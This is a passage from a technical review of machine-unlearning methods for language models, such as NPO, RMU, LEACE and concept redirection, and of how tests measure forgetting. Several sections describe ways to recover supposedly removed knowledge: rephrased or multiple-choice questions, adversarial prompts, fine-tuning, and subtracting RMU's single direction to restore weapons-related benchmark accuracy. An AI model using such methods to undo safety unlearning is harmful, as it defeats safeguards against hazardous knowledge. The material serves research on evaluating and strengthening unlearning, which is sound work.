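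The researchers then disabled each kind of head separately by replacing its outputs with average values. Without the token heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and find synonyms. Disabling the concept heads made it worse at translation and synonyms but left it able to copy nonsense. In both cases the model could still copy ordinary English words, because it could use the other kind of head.

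With 32 token heads disabled, the model began to paraphrase sentences it should have copied. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", and "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a one-line expression that produced the same list. In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B translated "child" from Spanish into Italian. They then inserted those outputs while the model translated another word from Japanese into Chinese, and it wrote the Chinese word for "child".

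A token ban takes effect after both routes have run. It blocks the exact word, but the concept heads can still raise the logits of other words with the same meaning. This may be why a model with "occur" banned wrote "happening" and another with "online" banned switched to the Russian spelling. This explanation is an inference, because Feucht and colleagues disabled heads rather than banning tokens, and they studied copying from a prompt, not recalling facts from training. The two routes were also less clearly separate in Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on much less text.

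### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

The main objection to probe results is that a hidden state may contain information that doesn't affect the model's output. A probe that detects "white bear" when the prompt is about white bears shows only that the model has processed the prompt. Ramnauth and Scassellati accept that their evidence is correlational and cannot show whether the traces help the model comply with the ban or merely occur when it complies.

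How much a trace in the hidden states matters depends on what the developer is worried about. If the weights are public and someone can read a phone number from the hidden states, the number has leaked, even if the model never uses it. If users see only the output, a trace matters only when some prompt or further training can make it affect that output. Testing for such an effect requires changing the hidden states and checking whether the output changes. Feucht and colleagues did this when they moved "child" from one translation to another, which is good evidence that the model uses the information the concept heads carry.

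Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on edited facts in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. After an edit, a model might complete "The President of the United States is" with the new name, but it could go back to the old one if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first. Using the logit lens, the researchers found that certain attention heads in the later layers were promoting the old answer. Setting these heads' outputs to zero in Llama-3-8B lowered the probability of the old answer from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised that of the new one from 16.5% to 20.7%.

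This shows that the heads help produce the old answer, but they account for only part of its probability. They may have copied the answer from the prompt instead of retrieving a memory that survived the edit, because all the prompts that triggered a relapse referred to the old answer and most named it outright. Xie and colleagues also tested an unlearned model, Llama-3.2-3B. They removed only the components of such heads that contributed most to the supposedly forgotten answer, and that answer's probability fell from 54.0% to 29.0%.

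An intervention can also mislead if it makes an answer more likely whether or not the answer is right. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a tiny network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, while keeping the part that compresses the input fixed. The output for B fell to almost zero because its score no longer reached the threshold for a response. Restoring one constant to its earlier value brought back much of the network's ability to detect B. The chance that it gave a higher output for an input with B than for one without rose from 50.5%, about the same as guessing, to 81.5%. Another intervention, which ignored the sign of the score, also increased the output, but mostly for inputs without B. This would have looked like a recovery on a test that used only inputs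 containing B.

When Samanta and colleagues let the compressing part change as well, restoring the constant no longer helped, and a linear probe reached only 51.1%, barely better than guessing. A more flexible probe, made of many small decision trees, still reached 72.2%. With a little random noise added to the hidden state, its accuracy fell to 50.2%, compared with 91.5% under the same noise before the suppression. The training had therefore left a very weak trace of B. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way, but their network is a clear example of a feature that survives after a linear probe can no longer detect it.

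## Unlearned models asked for the same fact in another form

Most people who use a language model can't read its hidden states, but they can ask a question in a different way. A developer who has made a model unlearn a fact therefore needs to know whether the model still gives that fact when the question takes a form the training didn't cover. The answer depends largely on what the training changes, and the most common methods target tokens.

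### Four ways to train a model to forget

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so it makes the tokens of the forget set less likely. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the question $x$, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Gradient ascent minimises the average logarithm of this probability over the forget set:

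$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

A logarithm has no lower limit, so the training has no natural stopping point. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's general ability soon fell to zero, and the model then wrote gibberish. In one case from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model asked about the jobs of an invented author's parents just repeated the word "always".

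Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to prevent this collapse. Its loss compares the current model with the original one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Its gradient for each example is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight

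$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is 0.18 once the answer has a tenth of its original probability, and 0.02 once it has a hundredth. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and the method turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set was the only method they tried that could make a model forget a tenth of the authors without losing much else.

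Refusal tuning trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the unwanted subject, without training against the old answer. Preference tuning uses DPO, which Paech and colleagues also tried against overused phrases, to make the model prefer a refusal to its original answer. NPO is DPO without the preferred answer.

### Token suppression learned into the weights

The losses for gradient ascent and NPO contain only the probabilities of the exact tokens in the forget set. Suppose the answer is a single token $t$ with probability $p_t$, and training could adjust every logit separately. A small step of gradient ascent of size $\eta$ would then change the logits by

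$$\Delta z_t = -\eta\,(1 - p_t), \qquad \Delta z_j = \eta\,p_j \quad \text{for } j \neq t$$

The target's logit falls and every other token's logit rises in proportion to that token's probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most. NPO multiplies all these changes by $w$, so the logits follow the same path more slowly.

With the earlier logits of 5, 3 and 1 for "violin", "fiddle" and "cello", banning "violin" gives "fiddle" a probability of 88.1% and "cello" 11.9%. If gradient ascent instead lowers "violin" to 1% in many small steps, "fiddle" ends up with 98.4% and "cello" with 0.6%. In this simple case, the training raises the probability of the synonym more than a ban does.

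Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, assume instead that the ratios between the other tokens stay the same. A synonym's probability then rises from $p_s$ to $p_s/(1 - p_t)$, the same value as under a token ban. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses the stronger concentration on the most likely output and calls it the squeezing effect.

Li and colleagues looked for this effect in Llama-3.2-1B. The model had learned that the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning with NPO, the probability of this answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model now wrote "She mainly writes in English." To check whether this was typical, they had a language model rate how close answers were in meaning to the originals. The answers after NPO were almost as close as the original model's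 most likely paraphrases, and much closer than those of a model retrained without the authors being unlearned.

Real training doesn't follow the calculation exactly, because all the logits depend on the same weights. Under gradient ascent, the most likely paraphrases first gained probability and then lost it as the model broke down. *ReLearn* (2025) reports that gradient ascent can also spread the probability over random tokens. Unlike a token ban, unlearning depends on context, so the model can learn to avoid "English" in answers about one author and still use the word elsewhere. Training can also change the hidden states, although the loss doesn't require it to remove the fact from them.

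One remedy is to suppress the likely alternatives too. Li and colleagues did this by adding the model's own most confident answers to the forget set. With their method, the small Llama model scored 0.61 on a combined scale of forgetting and general ability, compared with 0.58 for NPO and 0.64 for retraining. Zhai and colleagues instead made the top candidates about equally likely for the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase. On news articles, their method lowered the score for factual knowledge from 0.64 to 0.44, still above the 0.33 of a retrained model. Both methods cover more wordings of the answer, but a question can still call for an answer in tokens that neither targeted.

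### The same knowledge in four forms

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tested this in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* with the ORT benchmark. It covers 200 well-known people, such as Stephen King, whom models know from their ordinary training data. An evaluator can ask for a fact about them with a plain question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, or a question the model must answer one character at a time. The multiple-choice questions cover the same knowledge as the blanks, and the character-by-character questions cover the same knowledge as the plain questions.

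Ye and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer before and after unlearning. They applied gradient ascent and NPO to running text about each person, and refusal and preference tuning to questions and answers. The table shows how far the probability fell in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The figures in brackets are for facts the model was supposed to keep.

| Method | Question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled-out answer |
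|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient ascent | 42.47% (8.43%) | 48.95% (20.98%) | 20.03% (8.35%) | 14.62% (4.22%) |
| NPO | 46.81% (6.35%) | 53.37% (21.27%) | 19.63% (6.92%) | 17.33% (5.32%) |
| refusal tuning | 58.12% (48.11%) | 34.03% (29.11%) | 5.67% (5.29%) | 19.23% (13.91%) |
| preference tuning | 48.89% (33.03%) | 27.32% (20.42%) | 4.45% (1.20%) | 11.63% (6.07%) |

Gradient ascent made the correct answer about half as likely in fill-in-the-blank questions, but made the correct letter only a fifth less likely in multiple-choice questions. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the tokens each format requires. The training may lower the probability of "1947" in texts about Stephen King, but it doesn't target the letter "A", so the model can still answer "A" when "1947" is option A. The training also misses spelled-out answers, because the model uses different tokens for "author" when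 it writes the word one letter at a time.

Refusal tuning worked best on plain questions, the form used in training, and hardly at all on multiple choice. Even its success on plain questions looks doubtful, because the probability of the right answer also fell by 48.11% for facts that the model was meant to keep. The model had largely learned to refuse questions in general. On multiple choice, the reductions of 5.67% and 5.29% are so close that there is almost no sign that the model forgot the chosen people in particular.

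Some of the gap between the forms comes from the way ORT measures forgetting. If the multiple-choice questions have four options, random guessing gives the right letter 25% of the time. Gradient ascent lowered the right letter's probability from 71.48% to 57.16%. This is a 20% drop overall, but a 31% drop in the part above 25%. Longer answers also exaggerate a change, because their token probabilities are multiplied together. If each of three tokens becomes 20% less likely, the whole answer becomes 49% less likely. But length can't explain the result for spelled-out answers, which have the most tokens and still changed the least under gradient ascent.

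After NPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct had mostly lost the ability to spell out answers, whatever they were about. NPO reduced the probability of spelled-out answers by 79.51% for the facts the model was meant to forget, more than for any other form, but also by 71.56% for the facts it was meant to keep. Gradient ascent had a similar effect, with reductions of 54.78% and 41.51%. On multiple choice, gradient ascent and NPO reduced the right letter's probability by only 3.04% and 3.50%. An evaluator who tested only the facts meant to be forgotten could easily have mistaken the damage to Mistral's spelling for thorough forgetting.

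### Two sets of questions about one claim

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, separated training and testing more strictly. They extracted claims from scientific papers and wrote multiple-choice, true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions about each, along with questions about whether one statement explains another. They divided the questions into two sets, trained a model to unlearn one, and tested it on both.

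For claims from computer science, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct initially answered 94.21% of the first set and 89.17% of the second correctly. After training on the first set with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set, its accuracy fell to 58.20% on the first set but only to 88.24% on the second. Both sets covered the same claims, so the model had mainly become worse at the questions it had trained on.

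The pattern did not hold in every run. When OLMo trained on the second set instead, its accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on the first set and by only 6 on the second. NPO with a retain set reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on questions about medical claims from 71.92% to 26.66% on the set used in training and from 56.49% to 15.43% on the other. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 64.75% to 47.29%. The damage was uneven, since the model improved on the questions it was meant to keep answering correctly, which the training had included. The drop on the set not used in training may therefore be real forgetting, general damage, or both.

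The two studies also differ on which forms resist unlearning. Paul and colleagues found that simple forms such as true or false made forgetting easier, whereas in ORT multiple choice changed least under most methods. Paul and colleagues used the same kinds of question in training and testing, while ORT's training included no multiple-choice questions. How closely a test resembles the training probably matters more than how simple its form is.

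### Redirecting the name to another person

If a model can give the same answer in many forms, it may be better to change how it recognises the subject of the question. Ye and colleagues tried this with rank-one concept redirection, one of several methods that target a concept's internal representation. This method makes the model process the name "Stephen King" as if it referred to someone else, such as Donald Trump.

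The method changes one matrix, $W$, in the feed-forward part of an early layer. This part turns the hidden state into a vector $k$, then adds $v = Wk$ to the hidden state. Earlier research found that models collect information about a person at the last token of the name, where the feed-forward parts add facts about the person.

Ye and colleagues first run the model on five sentences that contain "Stephen King" and average the vectors $k$ at the last token of the name. The result, $k_f$, is the pattern that the edit will respond to. They then average the hidden states for "Stephen King" and for "Donald Trump", which gives $h_f$ and $h_t$. To move the hidden state from one to the other, the output for King, $v_f$, has to become

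$$v_r = v_f + (h_t - h_f)$$

The last step is to find a change $\Delta$ to $W$ that produces this output for $k_f$ and leaves other outputs alone. The researchers collect the vectors $k$ from 100,000 Wikipedia entries and construct a matrix $P$ that removes every direction these vectors use. Their solution for $\Delta$ simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{(h_t - h_f)\,k_f^\top P}{1 + k_f^\top P k_f}$$

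For a vector $k$ from the Wikipedia text, $Pk = 0$, so $\Delta k = 0$ and the output stays the same. For $k_f$, the output moves $s/(1+s)$ of the intended distance, where $s = k_f^\top P k_f$, which is nearly all of it when $s$ is large. The numerator of $\Delta$ is a column vector times a row vector, so $\Delta$ has rank one. The edit took 21 seconds per person and required no training, whereas preference tuning took up to 40 minutes.

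In Llama 3, redirection reduced the probability of the right answer by 71.47% for plain questions and 59.62% for fill-in-the-blank questions, more than any of the trained methods did. The reductions were only 24.50% for multiple choice and 28.72% for spelled-out answers. In multiple choice, the model still gave the right letter an average probability of 53.97%, about twice the 25% expected from guessing among four options. For facts the model was meant to keep, the reduction was at most 7.82% in any form. Mistral's reductions were 18.67% for multiple choice and 22.21% for spelled-out answers. NPO had reduced the spelled-out answers far more, but after redirection Mistral could still spell other answers as well as before, so the smaller reduction is better evidence of forgetting.

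The edited model may also replace a true answer with a false one. When Ye and colleagues asked for Stephen King's first novel, the model answered *The Art of the Deal*. In another answer it described King as "later known as Donald Trump", so it had not simply swapped one person for the other. False statements about a real person are a serious defect if the unlearning was meant to protect them. The edit also responds to the pattern for the name, so a question that describes King without naming him might not trigger it.

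### High forgetting scores and high leakage

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft measured how much a standard score can miss. They taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about the authors in TOFU and then made it unlearn two of them, with 20 questions each. They used four methods: NPO; SimNPO, a variant that drops the comparison to the original model; AltPO, a variant that also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers; and RMU, which pushes hidden states towards a random vector.

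TOFU's standard score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with one that never learned about the authors. For each question, an evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to a correct answer relative to several wrong ones. A statistical test compares these ratios for the two models, and its p-value is the score. A score near 1 means the test found little difference between the models, but the score covers only the benchmark's own questions.

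Gupta and colleagues then changed the questions in eight ways, using a second model to rewrite those that had failed to get the answer. A judge model rated from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, and replies scoring above 0.2 counted as leaks.

| Method | Forget quality | Average leakage | Leakage on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| no unlearning | – | 87.5% | – |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% |
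| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% |

In Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 30, 2026), a model unlearned with SimNPO was almost indistinguishable from one that had never learned about the authors, but when the questions were changed, it leaked nearly as often as a model with no unlearning. The paper describes this as a gap between appearing to forget information and resisting its recovery. The questions that leaked most varied by method, and the correlations between the methods' leakage scores were never higher than 0.29. A developer therefore can't assume that questions that fail to extract a fact from one unlearned model will also fail on another.

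The leakage rates are probably higher than what the models actually remembered, because 0.2 is a low threshold and the judge made mistakes. When one of the researchers checked ten replies by hand, the judge was right about seven. It had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed one real leak. One of the wrong answers gave the jobs of an author's parents as architect and journalist instead of florist and game developer, but still scored 0.739. Ten replies chosen to cover different situations are too few to estimate the judge's error rate.

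Some correct answers may also have been guesses. SimNPO's best example of a leak is that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which could be guessed from his name. The main comparison is with the model before unlearning. There are no leakage rates for a model that never learned about the authors, and such a model might score well above zero. But guessing can't explain every correct answer. After AltPO, the model still answered that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt, in the exact words of the reference answer. After NPO, it repeated a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his style.

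Multiple-choice questions leaked the least in Gupta and colleagues' study, but in ORT, by Ye and colleagues, they were the form that changed least after most unlearning methods. The results are compatible because Gupta and colleagues rated what a reply revealed, whereas Ye and colleagues measured the probability of a letter. Still, the differing results make it unwise to choose one form as the hardest test and skip the others.

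### Why neither failure nor success settles the matter

Suppose an unlearned model fails on 100 questions drawn at random from all the possible ways to ask for a fact. By the rule of three, at 95% confidence, it could still succeed on up to about 3% of all the possible questions. Real test sets are not random samples, and a person who wants the fact will look for the questions that work.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, recommend testing in three stages: the benchmark's own questions, versions that change the form but keep the meaning, and deliberate attempts to recover the information, including by further training. They add that even all three stages "cannot certify deletion". *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) points out that a model can pass every test of its output and still hold recoverable information, for instance behind the neurons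 that Yang and colleagues found to suppress answers.

Yoon and colleagues point out that training data can also teach a model skills. A model might fail every question about a set of deleted programming exercises and still write better programs because it was trained on them. They therefore recommend testing for abilities that came from the forget set, using tasks that don't ask about its contents.

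A correct answer can be misleading too, because a new form changes the difficulty as well as the wording. A multiple-choice question shows the model the right answer, and *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes pick the least wrong option. Spelling out an answer is hard even for a model that knows it. In ORT, before any unlearning, Mistral gave the right answer a probability of 64.03% when asked a plain question, but only 27.38% when it had to spell the answer out. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that current tests can overstate or understate how much a model has forgotten, partly because some teach the model the fact again.

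Comparing these results with those of a model that never learned the fact would make them easier to interpret. For the real people in ORT, that would require training a model without any text about them, which is why researchers often use invented authors.

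## Removing a concept from internal representations or from training data

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular answers, but the model can still express the same answer in other ways. Rank-one concept redirection avoided part of this problem by changing how a model recognises a name. Several other methods also act on internal representations. They erase a direction from the hidden states, scramble those states, or make the model represent a famous person as it would an unfamiliar one. Data filtering removes the material before training.

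### Erasing what a linear classifier can read

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives the most exact guarantee of any of these methods. It takes hidden states labelled, for example, as "about violins" or "not about violins", and makes the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from predicting the labels better than one that ignores the hidden states.

According to the paper's main theorem, this condition holds exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every label:

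$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every label } i$$

Here $X$ is the hidden state and $Z$ its label. One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average output for a group of hidden states with the same label equals its output for the group's average state. Under a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers, the average loss over a group is at least the loss for the group's average output. The classifier therefore can't do better than one given only the average state of each group. If those averages are identical, it can't do better than a classifier that ignores the hidden state.

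LEACE makes the averages identical with the formula

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ keeps only the directions that correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes at most one direction (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026), out of 4,096 in Llama-2-7B.

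In one test, the researchers used LEACE to remove gender from the hidden states that BERT, an older language model, computed for short biographies. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, then did no better than chance at predicting each person's gender. A profession classifier still got 77.3% right, down from 79.3%, and the gap between women and men in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited states, the gap rose to 0.158. This is probably because LEACE equalises the average hidden states for women and men over all biographies, but the averages for female and male surgeons, for example, can still differ.

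The theorem is also narrower than the phrase "no linear classifier" suggests. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 0 for every text without a violin. For texts about violins, it is −1 in three quarters of cases and 3 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so LEACE leaves the number unchanged, and logistic regression trained on it learns nothing. Yet a linear rule that labels a text "violin" whenever the number is below −0.5 is right for 75% of the violin texts and all of the others. A nonlinear rule that tests whether the number differs from 0 is always right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly points out that two groups can have equal averages while a linear score still tends to rank one above the other.

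The later layers of a language model are nonlinear too, so they may use information that a linear classifier misses. *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can block every nonlinear classifier without otherwise damaging the hidden states, unless they know in detail how the data arose. To erase a concept from a whole model, *LEACE* applies its formula at each layer in turn. Doing this for parts of speech raised LLaMA-7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas erasing random directions made no difference. This is good evidence that the model relies on grammatical information that a linear classifier can read, but it doesn't show whether erasing a much narrower concept, such as the violin, would stop a model from describing one.

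### Sending hidden states towards a random vector

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) doesn't look for a direction tied to the concept. It draws a random unit vector $u$, multiplies it by a large constant $c$, and trains the model to produce this vector whenever it reads text from the forget set. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the two terms of the loss:

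$$L_{\text{forget}} = \lVert h'_\ell - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h'_\ell - h_\ell \rVert^2$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the original model's hidden state at a chosen layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the new one. The retain term keeps hidden states for other text from changing.

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically why this changes the answers. Steering the hidden state towards a random vector makes the model less confident about the next token, so it writes something wrong or nonsensical. They also found that RMU worked less well in middle and later layers. To fix this, they replaced the fixed constant with a multiple of the original hidden state's length. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) also describes this change.

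In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced CUT, a forerunner of RMU with a more meaningful target. They compared the hidden states for prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", then pushed the model's hidden states for hazardous text in the direction from expert to novice. They tested CUT on WMDP, a set of 4,157 four-option questions about knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In the 34-billion-parameter model Yi, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the score on the general test MMLU fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%.

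CUT also passed two harder tests. Linear probes trained on the hidden states did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for adversarial prompts got answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps but only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. The researchers tried this search on only two questions. Li and colleagues say, however, that CUT does not prevent a model with public weights from relearning the material through further training.

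Because RMU uses one vector $u$ for the whole forget set, an attacker could try subtracting the hidden state's component along $u$. If training only added the vector, so that $h' = h + cu$, this would restore nearly all of the original hidden state. If training replaced $h$ with $cu$, the target set by the loss, the subtraction would leave nothing. Another LessWrong post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, reports that removing a single direction substantially raised the accuracy of RMU models on the biology questions, while removing random directions did not. A model unlearned with NPO regained 64% of the accuracy it had lost, and a model unlearned with gradient difference showed no confirmed recovery.

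So the RMU models still contained the information, partly hidden by a disturbance that an attacker could subtract. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) cites research by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning also largely reversed RMU's effect. Rewording was also effective in the study by Gupta and colleagues, where RMU leaked more than the three other methods.

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) is designed to remove a concept without making the model produce nonsense. As Kale and Harris describe it, ELM uses the model itself to classify whether text belongs to the unwanted concept. These classifications define a new distribution over outputs, and ELM trains a small, low-rank change to the weights so that the model matches it. ELM's developers tested it on biosecurity, cybersecurity and Harry Potter, checking whether the content was gone, whether the model still wrote coherently, and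 whether unrelated abilities survived.

The coherence criterion is useful because a model that produces gibberish on one subject reveals which subject its developer tried to remove. But a fluent wrong answer is no better evidence of removal than gibberish. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) evaluated ELM, RMU and six other methods on three model families. The title's claim of superficial removal is about unlearning methods in general, so it doesn't show how well ELM in particular resists prompt attacks.

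### Making a known person look unknown

In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) change a model's weights so that its hidden state for a person it should forget resembles its hidden states for names it doesn't know. Those names show what the hidden state should look like if the model had never heard of the person, which a random vector or a fluent wrong answer does not. Like the steering method in the Taboo experiment, this method uses sparse autoencoder features, but the steering method corrected hidden states as the model wrote instead of changing its weights.

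They first feed the model many names of real people and many invented ones. For each feature, they subtract the share of invented names that activate it from the share of real names that do. A feature with a difference above 0.4 counts as a "known" feature, and one with a difference below −0.4 counts as an "unknown" feature. Training then changes the hidden state at the last token of the target's name by minimising

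$$L = \sum_{j \in K} \max(z_j + c,\, 0) + \sum_{j \in U} \max(c - z_j,\, 0)$$

where $K$ and $U$ are the sets of known and unknown features, and $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ before the autoencoder decides whether it is active. With $c = 1$, as in the experiments, the loss reaches zero once every known feature is at −1 or below and every unknown feature is at 1 or above. Unlike gradient ascent, the training therefore has a natural end.

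The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on facts about 100 real people. The gradient ascent and RMU results are for the versions that trained only on the last token of the name.

| Method | Blanks | Questions | Adversarial prompts | Facts about others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80.7% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| gradient ascent | 71.2% | 66.7% | 58.6% | 83.8% |
| RMU | 56.9% | 49.4% | 64.5% | 83.8% |
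| known and unknown features | 46.2% | 37.9% | 56.3% | 83.5% |

The new method did best in every form, with little damage to other knowledge. But the model could still complete almost half of the blanks, and it gave the right answer to adversarial prompts more than half the time. In Gemma-2-9B, the average over the three forms fell only from 80.1% to 57.1%. These figures depend on when training stopped, since Yamashita and colleagues kept the last version of each model before its accuracy on other people fell by more than 10%.

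To see what had changed inside the models, they trained them further, until the models answered none of the questions about the target person or reached a limit of 200 rounds. They then converted the hidden state at the end of the person's name into its 50 most likely tokens, much as the logit lens does, and counted how many related to that person. The share was almost unchanged after gradient ascent but much lower after the new method, especially in the middle and later layers.

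This suggests that the method removes some of what the model associates with a name. However, the models with the cleaner hidden states were trained more heavily than those in the table, and the figures don't show how much other knowledge they kept. The models in the table kept their other knowledge but still answered many questions about the target. A measure of how often the known and unknown features were active is weaker evidence, because the training acted directly on such features. The main experiments did not include retraining, so it is unclear how quickly the facts would come back.

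### Unlearning facts that the model lists itself

A developer who wants to remove a person from a model may not know what the model has learned about them. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, ask the model. A triplet consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Harry Potter", "studied at" and "Hogwarts", and they define a concept as all the triplets that contain the target's name. If $g$ extracts the triplets from a text, $x$ is a prompt and $M(x)$ is the model's reply, then every triplet $\tau$ in the concept must satisfy

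$$\tau \notin g(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \tau \notin g\bigl(x + M(x)\bigr)$$

for every possible prompt. In words, the model must not complete a fact about the target unless the prompt already contains that fact. This is a demanding condition, but it is entirely about output. A model could meet it and still have every fact in its hidden states.

The method asks the model to list triplets about the target, has the original model check them, and turns each into a sentence. It then uses gradient ascent or NPO to lower the probability of the text after the name in each sentence. It repeats the request throughout training so that it can also suppress facts still available to the model. It also trains against longer descriptions written by the original model.

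In tests on 30 real people, Mistral-7B no longer completed any of the facts about the target that it had completed before, and it never identified the target from a description with the name blanked out. When the new method used gradient ascent, the model still identified 69.8% of other people and completed 84.0% of the facts about them. Ordinary gradient ascent on Wikipedia text also reduced the target's scores to zero, but the model then identified only 9.3% of other people and completed 12.4% of the facts about them. The new method did more damage to Llama-3.1-8B, which then identified only 49.3% of other people.

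The blanks came in several phrasings of each relation, so the result covers some variation in wording. But zero accuracy can be suspicious, because a model that had never heard of someone would still guess some nationalities and occupations correctly. A model that gets none right may have learned to avoid the right answer, like the models of Yang and colleagues that scored below chance, or it may have stopped giving sensible answers about that person. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between the two. Yamashita and colleagues tried up to ten training lengths for each person and reported the best result, which makes every method in the comparison look better than it would in practice. The main experiments did not use probes or retraining.

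### What "concept-level" describes

All of these methods aim to work at the concept level, but each uses only examples of the concept. LEACE uses labelled hidden states, RMU uses a collection of texts, the method with known and unknown features uses the last token of a name, and the triplet method uses a list of sentences. Whether the effect extends to the rest of the concept depends on how the model generalises from these examples.

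Removal clearly generalises to some extent. Li and colleagues trained CUT on research papers, not on their benchmark questions. Accuracy fell about as far on 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish as it did on the published ones. In the triplet study, Mistral had listed only 38.0% of the facts it had learned about the target, yet after the removal it completed none of them. Prompting for each type of relation separately captured 88.0%, and the main benefit was less damage to knowledge about other people.

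But CUT also greatly lowered scores on the virology and computer security sections of MMLU, which cover introductory knowledge that Li and colleagues wanted to keep. Unlearning therefore affects material similar to the training examples, which may leave out part of the target concept and include some related concepts.

### When a concept also has harmless uses

For many subjects, a developer doesn't want to remove the whole concept. Knowledge of encryption, for example, helps banks as well as criminals. Kale and Harris built their benchmark to measure this problem. They took harmful answers on 68 concepts, including cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. For each one, they had GPT-5 write a harmless question and answer about the same concept, which gave 2,583 pairs. They trained models on both halves and then used four methods to unlearn the harmful half.

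A judge model scored replies to harmful questions for harmfulness and replies to harmless questions for helpfulness. The separation is the difference between the two scores. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including those for UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own output probabilities with the probabilities of unwanted tokens lowered.

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
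|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| trained on harmless half and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| trained on harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

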